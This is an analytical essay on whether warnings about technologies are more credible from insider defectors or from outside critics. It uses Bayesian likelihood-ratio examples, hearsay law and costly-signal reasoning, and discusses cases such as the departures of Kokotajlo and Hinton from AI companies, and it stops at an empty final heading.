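# Insider defectors and outside critics: whose warnings about a technology are believed, and whose prove right

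## Insiders, defectors and outside critics: what a warning can show

Public warnings about a technology come both from people who helped build it and from people who had no part in it. Tobacco, nuclear weapons, social media and artificial intelligence have all had critics of both kinds, often making much the same claim, but audiences treat the two groups differently. By the time the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and began to speak about the dangers of AI, the industrialist Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former statesman Henry Kissinger had all given warnings of their own. Yet the worries of AI researchers were "attracting particular attention", according to *Heed the warning signs?*, an Associated Press story in The Christian Science Monitor. Whether insiders deserve the extra attention is harder to settle.

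### Who counts as an insider

An *insider defector* is someone who has worked on a technology or for its maker and now publicly warns against it, whether or not they have left. A recent example is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. His resignation posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). An older example is Jeffrey Wigand, former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson.

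A *serving insider* warns about a technology while still employed in building it. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend. He held that post when he replied that Coxon was correct, as reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

An *outside critic* has neither built the technology nor worked for its maker. Outside critics include academics, journalists, campaigners and people the technology has hurt. One example is Sarah Myers West, managing director of the nonprofit AI Now Institute, who said in the same 2023 story that the harms of current AI systems fall unevenly and deepen existing inequality.

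Many people fit more than one of these categories, and Hinton is the obvious example. According to his University of Toronto biography, he had a long academic career and worked half-time for Google only from 2013 to 2023. His *creator status*, meaning that he helped to invent the technology, therefore rests largely on work he did in universities, though the headlines were about his leaving Google. He also did not cut every tie to the industry. Courthouse News reported that, when asked about his investments in Cohere, another AI company, he said he had no plans to pull them because language models have many helpful uses.

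Investors are also hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. Roger McNamee invested early in Facebook and advised its co-founder Mark Zuckerberg before becoming one of the company's sharpest critics, as Snyder (2019) recounts. Such an adviser hears the founder's plans but may never see the code. In other cases, the nature of the departure is disputed. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, left in December 2020 after the company asked her to withdraw a paper on racial bias in language models. She said that Google had terminated her, while Google's head of AI research said that she had offered to resign and the company had accepted, according to Fortune (2020). Anyone who takes a resignation as proof of conviction would need to know which account is right.

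Lawmakers have defined protected whistleblowers differently. The European Union's whistleblower directive (2024) protects people who learned of a breach "in a work-related context", including shareholders, board members, unpaid trainees and anyone working under a contractor or supplier. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 bill, lists current and former employees and independent contractors, but not investors. The European approach, which depends on how a person got the information, is probably the better guide for anyone weighing a warning, because what someone was in a position to see matters more than their contractual status.

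### Expertise and trustworthiness

Psychologists use the term *source credibility* for how expert and how trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be. Expertise is how likely the speaker is to know, and trustworthiness is how likely they are to report honestly what they think. Speakers often have one without the other. A chief engineer may know a product better than anyone but have strong reasons to promote it, while a sincere campaigner may know very little chemistry. Sperber et al. (2010), writing on how people guard against misinformation, hold that the major problem with what others tell us lies more in their interests and honesty than in their competence.

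Ordinary listeners seem to judge a witness's trustworthiness separately from the witness's access to accurate information. In *Can a Bayes' Net approach capture intuitive use of sequential testimonies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues built a model of courtroom testimony that treats the two as independent. Across two studies, the model matched people's ratings of a defendant's likely guilt well.

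Leaving a company mostly affects a person's trustworthiness. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that his praise for Google would be "much more credible" now that he no longer worked there, a point that coverage of his departure tended to skip. He knew no more about Google after leaving, but he no longer had an obvious reason to flatter it.

A speaker can also be untrustworthy without lying. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies might back more promising drugs, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The rest could arise even if few of the researchers said anything they thought false.

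### Why belief and accuracy need separate evidence

Psychologists measure expertise and trustworthiness as the audience perceives them. Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one, which a person can have without the expertise. In his account, an expert holds a substantial body of true beliefs in a field and can apply them to new questions. An experiment in which people find a former employee more convincing than a professor is therefore evidence of whom people believe, and does not show whether former employees are right more often. A count of views is weaker evidence still, since it does not even show that the viewers believed what they read.

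We can find out who was right only by looking at what the technology went on to do. Laypeople can sometimes do this themselves, because some questions that only experts can answer at first become easy for anyone to answer later. Goldman gives the example of a solar eclipse. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether Santa Fe would see one on a given day in April 2130, but on the day itself anyone in the street there will be able to tell. They can then check which experts were right.

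Warnings are harder to check than predictions of eclipses. Many don't say when the harm will happen. When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look mistaken from a distance. A *false alarm* is a warning of harm that did not come and would not have come even without precautions. The second condition can be very hard to establish.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when two experts disagree: the arguments each one gives, how many other experts agree, what third parties (including the bodies that grant credentials) think of each expert's competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He suspects that track records may be the best of the five. Having worked for the maker of a technology is a kind of credential, and leaving changes a person's interests. But most defectors have no track record, because most people defect only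 once.

Legal protection for a whistleblower doesn't show that the warning is correct. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that under the American bill, a whistleblower need only have acted in good faith and need not prove that anyone broke the law. That seems a sensible rule for deciding whom an employer may punish, but people who act in good faith are often wrong.

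### Four kinds of claim

How much inside access is worth depends on what the speaker is claiming. Imagine an engineer who resigns from a company that makes batteries for storing solar power at home, and who then posts four sentences:

- "In March I watched three out of two hundred test batteries catch fire." This reports a *fact seen*.
- "They burn because of the new, thinner film between the electrodes." This asserts a *cause*.
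- "Within five years these batteries will have burned down hundreds of houses." This is a *forecast*.
- "Management shipped them anyway because it wanted to beat a rival to market." This describes a *motive*.

Access helps most with claims about what the insider saw. The engineer was in the room, where almost no outside critic could have been. A listener can also check such a claim without knowing anything about batteries. Goldman compares expert testimony with eyewitness testimony, where a juror can find out whether the witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Here, a listener could check the test log and the building's entry records, and ask the two colleagues who were holding the fire extinguishers.

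The insider's advantage is smaller when the question is what caused the fires. The engineer has the design files and the test data, but showing that the film caused the fires requires comparing these batteries with others that use the old film and with other makers' products. An independent fire investigator who has taken apart burnt batteries from ten manufacturers may be better placed to make that comparison.

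The claim about motive mixes observation with inference. If the engineer heard a manager say in a meeting that the launch could not wait, or kept an email saying so, that is valuable first-hand evidence. Working out what the managers wanted still requires an inference, and an engineer who left on bad terms may be quick to draw it.

Inside access helps least with the forecast. The number of houses that burn will depend on sales, on how well electricians install the batteries, and on whether a regulator orders a recall, and the engineer saw none of this from the laboratory. More generally, the philosopher Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts suffer from much the same cognitive biases. This claim is sweeping, but even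 if it is true, it concerns judgement under uncertainty, so it does not count against an engineer's report of a fire she saw.

Real warnings combine all four, and readers who believe one sentence easily believe the next. Suppose a journalist confirms the three fires. That makes the forecast of house fires more plausible, because batteries that burn in testing are more likely to burn in houses. But the test log supports that forecast equally whether it comes from the engineer or an outside critic.

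### How far a warning should move a listener

Probability theory has a standard measure of how much any piece of evidence should change a belief, and it works for warnings. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{danger is real})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{danger is not real})}$$

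A listener starts with some odds that the danger is real and multiplies them by this ratio:

$$\text{odds after the warning} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the home battery is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. The listener also judges that the engineer's warning is ten times as likely if the battery is dangerous as if it is safe. The warning then raises the odds to 10 to 9, a probability of 10/19, or about 53%.

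Suppose that 100 of 1,000 products are dangerous, and that engineers quit and warn the public about half of the dangerous products and one in twenty of the safe ones. The public then hears 50 justified warnings and 45 mistaken ones. Although a warning is ten times as likely when the danger is real, only about 53% of warnings are justified, because safe products are so much more common. That is still far above the 10% of all products that are dangerous, and enough reason to investigate.

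Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) explain in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is just as likely whether a claim is true or false, has no effect on belief, however much of it there is. A listener learns nothing about a battery's safety from a speaker who would have given the same warning about a perfectly safe one, no matter how vivid the warning is or what the speaker gave up to deliver it.

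Hahn and colleagues also show what happens when the listener is unsure whether the speaker is reliable. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the engineer is perfectly reliable, warning if and only if the danger is real, and a 40% chance that she is unreliable, warning half the time whether or not the danger is real. Then the probability of a warning is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 if the battery is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe. The ratio is 4, so a warning raises the listener's probability that the battery is dangerous from 10% to only about 31%. A stronger message would not raise it further, because the reliable engineer is already assumed to be perfect; the listener would have to trust the engineer more.

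The number of people giving a warning can mislead in a similar way. If a second engineer resigns with the same warning, reached independently and with the same ratio of 10, the listener should go from 53% to about 92%. If the second engineer would have echoed the first whether or not the battery was dangerous, the figure stays at 53%. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, and proves that even one who agrees only some of the time adds nothing, as long as the agreement is no more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. This applies both to colleagues who ate lunch together for three years and to campaigners who all read the same newsletter.

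Insiders' silence is also evidence, but if worried insiders usually keep quiet, it is only weak evidence that a product is safe. In 2023 many leaders of AI companies signed an open letter about the risk of extinction from AI. In The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety, described the letter as a "coming-out" for some who had previously voiced such concerns only in private.

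Lund and Iyer (2022), who study how experts present evidence, object to a common shortcut in which listeners multiply their own odds by the likelihood ratio an expert announces. This departs from Bayesian reasoning, which requires the listener's own ratio. The 10 in the battery example is therefore the listener's estimate of how people like this engineer behave, not the engineer's estimate of how strong her evidence is, and two sensible listeners may well choose different values.

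Much of the disagreement over insider warnings can be read as a disagreement about that number. Some people think those who leave deserve extra weight, since they have seen the technology from within and have usually given something up to speak. Others would give the extra weight to outside critics, because they do not share the builders' interests and habits of mind and are often closer to the people who get hurt. Still others think insider status should count for nothing in itself, and that listeners should go by the evidence offered and the speaker's record of being right.

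## The case for giving more weight to insiders who leave

People who would give insider defectors extra weight argue that defectors have seen things outside critics cannot, that they speak against their own interests, and that they give something up to do so. If that is right, an insider would rarely resign and raise the alarm over a safe product, so such a warning is strong evidence that the product is unsafe.

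### What insiders can see

AI companies know a great deal about their systems that nobody else does. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from current and former staff of AI companies, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) listed some of it: what the systems can and cannot do, how well the protective measures work, and how likely different kinds of harm are. They wrote that the companies had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. More than two years later, Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

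According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), a safety committee of OpenAI's board supposedly has the power to halt the release of a model. Although this power is public knowledge, it takes an insider to see whether the committee uses it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, gave an insider's account of a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. In a New York Times story reprinted by the NZ Herald, he said that the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. He also said he was told that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some colleagues believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesman denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Kokotajlo's account of the tests is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than a first-hand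 report. But an outside critic would not have known to ask about the tests, and Kokotajlo named a company, a country and a year, which could be checked against the two companies' records.

### Statements against interest

American courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, because the speaker might have been lying or mistaken and the other side cannot cross-examine them. Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for certain statements against the speaker's own interests. The statement must be one that a reasonable person "would have made only if the person believed it to be true" because, when made, it so badly damaged the speaker's finances or property, undermined their legal claim against someone else, or exposed them to a lawsuit or prosecution.

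In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reasoned that even people who are not especially honest tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. The same reasoning applies to an employee who owns shares in their company and announces that its main product is dangerous. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether ordinary audiences reason this way too.

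The hearsay exception for statements against interest concerns only what the speaker believed. The advisory committee's introduction to the hearsay rules, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), lists perception, memory and narration as the factors to weigh in a witness's testimony. Speaking against one's interest is reassuring about narration, but sincere people may still have seen badly or remember wrongly. Lawyers sometimes blur this distinction. A report on evidence rules from the New Jersey Courts quotes a handbook's claim that nobody would knowingly make a self-damaging statement "unless it were true", which is much stronger than "unless they believed it".

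*Williamson* adds a limit that matters even more for resignation letters. Police had caught a man with cocaine in his rental car, and he confessed but said the drugs belonged to Williamson. The Court read the exception for statements against interest narrowly, so that it covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. A researcher might write, "I spent two years building something I think is unsafe, and my managers were reckless." The admission is against the writer's interest, but the accusation blames someone else and may even improve the writer's reputation, so on the Court's reasoning the admission should not make the accusation more credible.

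In criminal cases, a party who offers a qualifying statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution must also show corroborating circumstances. An amendment extended this requirement to statements that prosecutors offer, according to a 2010 committee note on Justia. The exception only lets the jury hear the statement, and jurors still decide whether to believe it.

The federal rule applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify. Journalists and regulators are usually in a better position because they can question a defector directly.

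### Advice from a biased adviser

The political scientist Randall Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, gave a more general reason to listen when people speak against their known leanings. He modelled a rational decision maker who has to rely on imperfect advice. The adviser knows more but reduces that knowledge to a simple recommendation, and bias affects the point at which the adviser switches from one recommendation to another.

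Suppose a loyal employee and a habitual critic read the same test report on a new product. The employee says "stop" only if the results are terrible, while the critic says "stop" unless they are nearly perfect. The employee's "stop" is therefore much stronger evidence that the results are bad, even though both have the same information.

Some invented numbers show how much more. Let the loyal employee say "stop" with probability 0.3 if the product is dangerous and 0.01 if it is safe, a likelihood ratio of 30. Let the critic say it with probability 0.95 if the product is dangerous and 0.6 if it is safe, a ratio of about 1.6. For a listener who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the odds after each warning are:

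$$\text{loyal employee: } \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.3}{0.01} \approx 3.33 \qquad \text{habitual critic: } \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.95}{0.6} \approx 0.18$$

Converted back into probabilities, and with the figures for a speaker who does not say "stop", the listener's belief that the product is dangerous becomes:

| Speaker | Says "stop" | Does not say "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal employee | 77% | 7% |
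| Habitual critic | 15% | 1.4% |

Suppose a listener would halt the product only if it were more likely dangerous than safe. The critic's advice can't change that decision, because it leaves the probability of danger at either 15% or 1.4%, but the employee's "stop" would. This logic underlies Calvert's result that a rational decision maker should sometimes practise selective exposure, seeking advice from people who already share their leaning. The result holds even if biased advice is no easier to get and has no value in itself. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the model to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a proposal's bad consequences in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

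The table also shows a weakness in relying on loyal employees. If the possible harm is so bad that the listener would halt the product at a 5% chance of danger, the starting 10% is enough to halt it. The employee's silence lowers the chance only to 7%, so the product stays halted, but the critic's silence lowers it to 1.4%, and the listener can go ahead. The employee also keeps quiet about 70 of every 100 dangerous products, so anyone who waits for loyal staff to object will miss most of the dangers.

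Many defectors may also not resemble the loyal employee. Kokotajlo had worked at an AI safety organisation before he joined OpenAI, so alarm from him was less surprising than it would have been from the head of sales. The extra weight given to a surprising warning should also shrink with repetition. A loyal employee's first public warning goes against their inclination, but by the twentieth interview they have become a habitual critic, and listeners should weigh their warnings accordingly.

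Better knowledge makes up for bias only to a point. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader choosing between a politically aligned adviser and one who is better informed but more biased. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful, but eventually replaces the informed adviser if the bias keeps growing.

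### What a sacrifice can prove

A *costly signal* is an act that shows what someone believes because it requires too much sacrifice to be worth faking. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain how employers could learn something about job applicants from their education, even if it taught the applicants nothing useful. The same reasoning applies to resignations.

Take two engineers who both say that their company's battery is dangerous. One believes it, and the other wants attention. Resigning in protest tells them apart when the cost falls between what each of them would gain by it:

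$$\text{faker's gain} < \text{cost of leaving} < \text{sincere engineer's gain}$$

The sincere engineer's gain from leaving includes a clear conscience and the hope of preventing fires. Suppose that gain is worth $2 million to her, while the faker expects $300,000 in speaking fees. If leaving costs $1 million, only the sincere engineer leaves. At $100,000, both leave, and the public cannot tell them apart. At $3 million, both stay, and the public hears nothing.

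A warning can be much more convincing when giving it requires a sacrifice. Suppose that 30% of engineers working on dangerous batteries sincerely think them dangerous, compared with 1% of those working on safe ones, and that another 10% of each group would fake a warning if they lost nothing by it. With no sacrifice required, 40% of the first group and 11% of the second would give warnings. An engineer's warning is then 3.6 times as likely if the batteries are dangerous, which is enough to raise a listener's estimate of the chance that they are dangerous from 10% to 29%. If a sacrifice deters only the fakers, the ratio rises to 30 and the listener's estimate to 77%.

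But the cost of speaking out doesn't prevent sincere mistakes. If 20% of engineers working on safe batteries also sincerely thought them dangerous, the ratio would be 1.5, and a warning would raise the listener's estimate only to 14%, even if every one of those engineers had given up a fortune to speak.

### Kokotajlo's equity

Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in April 2024 is an unusually well-documented sacrifice. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or telling anyone they had signed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his stake was worth roughly $1.7 million, while TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) put it at about $2 million. In a LessWrong forum discussion started by the user simeon_c,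 Kokotajlo said the stake was hard to value but probably made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Most of Kokotajlo's colleagues had signed the document, Gizmodo reported. But signing did not always show indifference to the risks. Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that some friends had signed on their last day without reading the document, which mentioned the equity at the top and the ban on criticism a couple of pages later. He and his wife also seriously considered the argument that he could sign and criticise OpenAI anyway, because the company would never dare to sue.

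Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause, and the company promised to drop it and release former employees from it. Kokotajlo's refusal is still a costly signal, because that depends on the loss he expected when he refused, just as the hearsay exception depends on the speaker's interests at the time of the statement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, may have fared worse. He had no vested equity when he left, and Kokotajlo believes that OpenAI offered to let some vest if Aschenbrenner signed, and that he declined.

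All this is strong evidence that Kokotajlo sincerely valued his freedom to criticise OpenAI. But he wrote on LessWrong that, although he wanted to keep that freedom, he was not yet sure what he would want to say. His sacrifice therefore gives much less support to any particular claim he made later, such as his 70% estimate of the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

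His reasons also show why the dollar value of a sacrifice can mislead. He told Patel he was influenced partly by his belief that superintelligent AI would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, which made him wonder what extra money would be worth afterwards. He added that two years at OpenAI had left him with plenty of money. Someone who expects the world to change that much gives up less, in their own view, than a colleague saving for a forty-year retirement. So the people most willing to forfeit their shares may be those with the most extreme views, whether or not those views are accurate.

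AI staff now have a lot to lose by leaving. Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that this average is the highest of any tech startup in history. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon gave up equity to leave Anthropic.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the law

Kokotajlo was one of thirteen people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. Hinton and fellow AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

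As long as governments did not effectively oversee the companies, Hilton and colleagues argued, current and former employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks in question were not yet regulated. The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

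- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate by withholding vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff voice such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to punish anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

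Lawmakers have since met some of these demands. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. It also requires the largest developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. But these protections apply only to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and they do not cover disclosures to the press.

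The European Union's AI Act applies the bloc's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive also protects people who go public under certain conditions, such as when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, which comes close to the letter's last demand. The 2025 US bill would extend protection to AI workers nationwide. Karl Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cited further firings at OpenAI as evidence that self-policing is risky. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so one would expect him to hold this view.

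Legal protection makes each warning weaker evidence of danger, because it makes speaking less risky. Suppose a new law doubles the share of dangerous batteries that engineers warn about, from 30% to 60%, but raises the share of safe ones from 1% to 5%. The likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 12, so a listener who started with a 10% estimate that a battery was dangerous would raise it to 57% after a warning, instead of 77%. The law still seems worthwhile, because the public hears about twice as many real dangers and 57% is more than enough to justify an investigation. Kokotajlo told Patel that making it legal to tell the government about a dangerous project would be enough for some people to speak up, even without protection from retaliation.

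### What defectors gain by leaving

Leaving a company changes a person's interests but does not remove them. A defector may become famous, sell a book or get a job with a campaign group, and an alarming warning may help with each of these. Five months after Kokotajlo resigned, TIME named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI, and he now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI. On LessWrong, simeon_c suggested that funders give him money, partly to encourage others to refuse such agreements. Another commenter thought that anyone who had signed one with a major AI company should probably be ruled out of leadership in AI safety. Refusing to sign could therefore help someone who wanted a career in that field.

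Insiders who leave can also have competing interests. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who described AI labs as stuck in a "Red Queen's race", talked to Fortune (2026) about the company he had founded a day earlier. He still held locked-up OpenAI equity that made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

The best reply to this objection is that later rewards cast doubt on a defector's sincerity only if the defector expected them. Kokotajlo told Patel that he had expected a little news story and some approval from people in AI safety. Few people would give up most of their savings for that. But the reply gets weaker with every famous defection, because an employee who resigns in 2026 has seen what happened to Kokotajlo. If the faker in the battery example expects $1.2 million in fees and book sales, a sacrifice of $1 million no longer distinguishes him from the sincere engineer.

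A listener should therefore compare what a defector stood to lose on the day they left with what they could reasonably have hoped to gain. That comparison is of little use for judging what the same person claims three years later, when their salary may depend on the danger still being real. It matters least for reports of what they saw before leaving, because others can check them.

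## The case for giving more weight to outside critics

Maria Farrell, a writer who has long worked on the non-profit side of tech, thinks that for many executives, leaving a company is the start of a second career rather than the sacrifice that defectors' supporters describe. In "The Prodigal Techbro", an essay for The Conversationalist (2020), she argued that some of the attention these executives get should go to people who had warned about the same companies for years. She and others who share this view give four main reasons: outside critics often spoke first, they did not profit from the harm, people a technology hurts notice things its builders miss, and insiders favour remedies that keep insiders important.

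### The prodigal tech bro

In the biblical parable of the prodigal son, one brother stays home to work the farm while the other squanders his inheritance, comes back and gets a feast. In Farrell's version, a tech executive suddenly sees his former employer as toxic, and newspapers, think tanks and publishers welcome him as an expert on how to tame it. She wishes such men well, and is glad that McNamee testified to Congress about Facebook. But she questions why they get moral and expert authority as well as a second chance, while activists who were doing the work all along struggle for attention and money.

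Farrell also complains that the executives skip the remorse. The prodigal son ends up starving in a pigsty and decides to beg his father for work as a servant. The executives, she writes, go straight from building something harmful to advising the public about it, without admitting that they got things wrong and hurt people. One of her examples is Ross Lajeunesse, a lobbyist who joined Google in 2008, left in 2019 and wrote that the company had changed. Farrell disagreed: "It just started treating some of its insiders like it already treated outsiders."

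Remorse can affect a defector's credibility, because defectors who explain their mistake also show what changed their minds. If that was a document from inside the company, the public has learned something, but the departure adds little when the facts had been in newspapers for ten years, and the defector may simply have followed public opinion. Contrition also doesn't satisfy everyone. In *A Necessary Credential*, an essay for the magazine The Drift, Kelley describes wealthy former executives wringing their hands in a Netflix docudrama as a "classic pursuit of absolution by admission".

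Farrell's deeper worry is moral hazard. If people can take the money, enjoy themselves and still become respected critics when public opinion turns, they have less reason to behave well from the start. That is a good argument about whom to reward but a weaker one about whom to believe, since defectors may well know more about the industry's misconduct than critics who never took part. And if nobody rewarded defectors, fewer would come forward, and the public would learn less about what happens inside these companies.

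### The insider-critic as a media role

Former insiders became prominent partly because few journalists covered the industry. The writer Joanne McNeil recalls in Nieman Lab's *The end of the Silicon Valley insider–critic* that in 2011, anyone curious about a new Facebook feature might have ended up reading the blog of somebody who had worked on it. This produced a generation of "veteran tech critics" with ties to the companies they discussed. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, news organisations assigned reporters to cover technology full-time.

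McNeil thought the insiders' authority was fading. The public was beginning to see that the industry's problems dated from its beginnings, and there were now plenty of reporters and commentators who had never taken Silicon Valley money, whom she called "the real experts". She also pointed out that treating insiders as experts helps a company's defenders. In 2019, for example, The New York Times published an article by Nick Clegg, a Facebook vice-president, arguing against breaking up the company.

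Kelley is less sure that the role is disappearing. She expects layoffs to produce more professional tech critics, whose industry experience "becomes the necessary credential" when it might have disqualified them. Events so far support her view. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts reached a very large audience in September 2026, although Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that he was echoing concerns already raised by people inside and outside the industry.

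Commenting on *The Prodigal Tech Bro* (2020), Farrell's post about the essay on the blog Crooked Timber, one reader explained this kind of attention by arguing that people click on stories of betrayal, and that a lifelong critic of big tech who criticises it again has betrayed nobody. The reader doubted that activists would be heard any better if the repentant executives kept quiet. If that is right, Farrell's proposed remedy would take away the defectors' audience without giving it to anyone else.

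### The value of having warned first

Farrell lists friends and acquaintances who did not need to change their minds about the technology industry. Gus Hosein, who runs the charity Privacy International, had worked on technology and human rights for over 20 years. Bianca Wylie had helped slow a "smart city" project in Toronto by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google. McNeil recalls that protesters were blocking Google's commuter buses in 2013, and asks why anyone should now listen to the people who were riding in them.

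An early warning has one clear advantage as evidence, because the critic cannot have been copying a popular view. But its value depends on how much else the critic warned about. Suppose 10 of 100 new technologies turn out to be harmful. One critic warns about 90 of the 100, including all 10 harmful ones. Another warns about 12, of which 6 are harmful. A warning from the second critic is better evidence of harm, because half of that critic's warnings are right, compared with one in nine of the first critic's.

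| | Harmful technologies warned about | Safe technologies warned about | Likelihood ratio | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic who warns about 90 | 10 of 10 | 80 of 90 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Critic who warns about 12 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 90 | 9 | 50% |

The first critic foresaw every disaster, but her warnings barely raise a listener's estimate of the chance of harm above the initial 10%. The second critic is much more useful, despite having missed four disasters.

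Correctly predicting an extreme event may indicate poor judgement. Denrell and Fang (2010) showed this with a formal model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts from The Wall Street Journal. People who read too much into thin evidence make more extreme predictions, so they are over-represented among those who get an extreme event right. Denrell's example, reported by Warwick Business School, is Sung Won Sohn, one of the few forecasters to predict a bout of high inflation. Sohn attributed his forecast to a visit to a California manufacturer who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

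A critic must also have predicted the harm that occurred. The bus protesters were mainly angry about rising rents and private coaches using public stops. They may have been right about both, but that is little evidence that they foresaw the spread of disinformation on social media. Wylie's warnings are easier to judge, because they concerned one project in one city.

### Money and other interests

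Outside critics do not earn a salary from the technology they criticise, so they have one less reason to play down its dangers. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that independent experts are sceptical of research on toxicity or pollution that chemical and mining companies have paid for. In the study of AI's harms, by contrast, corporate researchers were central. Google and Microsoft hired the field's leading experts, gave out grants and in 2016 were the only corporate sponsors of its main workshop on fairness.

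Working outside a company does not guarantee independence from its money. McNeil's "veteran tech critics" include academics on fellowships that Microsoft funded. Some academics have turned such money down. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, refused a $60,000 grant from Google in protest at its treatment of Gebru and her colleagues. Like a resignation, his refusal is a costly signal, though a smaller one than Kokotajlo's.

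Critics who take no company money still have interests. Activists compete with defectors for grants, speaking invitations and newspaper space, as Farrell's complaint about "scarce resources" shows. Kelley observes that professional tech critics "will only survive as long as their adversary does", which is equally true of a campaign group whose staff have never worked in tech. Someone who has fought large companies for 20 years may also find it hard, for ideological reasons, to conclude that a particular product is harmless. Such a person resembles the habitual critic in Calvert's model, whose objections are weak evidence but whose silence is reassuring, so an all-clear from Privacy International would be strong evidence that a product is harmless.

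### What affected people notice

The strongest reason to listen to outsiders is that some faults are easiest to see for the people they affect. Joy Buolamwini, a Ghanaian American master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that some face-detection software worked less well on Black people than on white people. She and Gebru, who was then at Microsoft, tested commercial services that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. In February 2018 they published evidence that services from IBM and Microsoft were nearly perfect on white men but highly inaccurate on Black women, apparently because the training photographs included too few Black women. Both companies issued contrite statements.

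Builders can notice such problems too. Simonite describes how Margaret Mitchell, who is white, was training image-captioning software at Microsoft when she saw it label a pale figure a "person" and a dark-skinned one a "Black person". Inioluwa Deborah Raji helped a startup build a filter for nudity and violence, and her team found that it was more likely to flag images of people of colour.

Being affected by a technology, like having inside access to it, helps most with reporting facts. Buolamwini's experience could show that the software failed, but it took a systematic test to show how often and for whom. Gebru went further in an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), saying that the people most affected by a technology should have a very big say in it from the beginning. That is mainly a claim about who should hold power, and it could be right even if affected people were no better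 than anyone else at predicting harm.

### Whose remedies?

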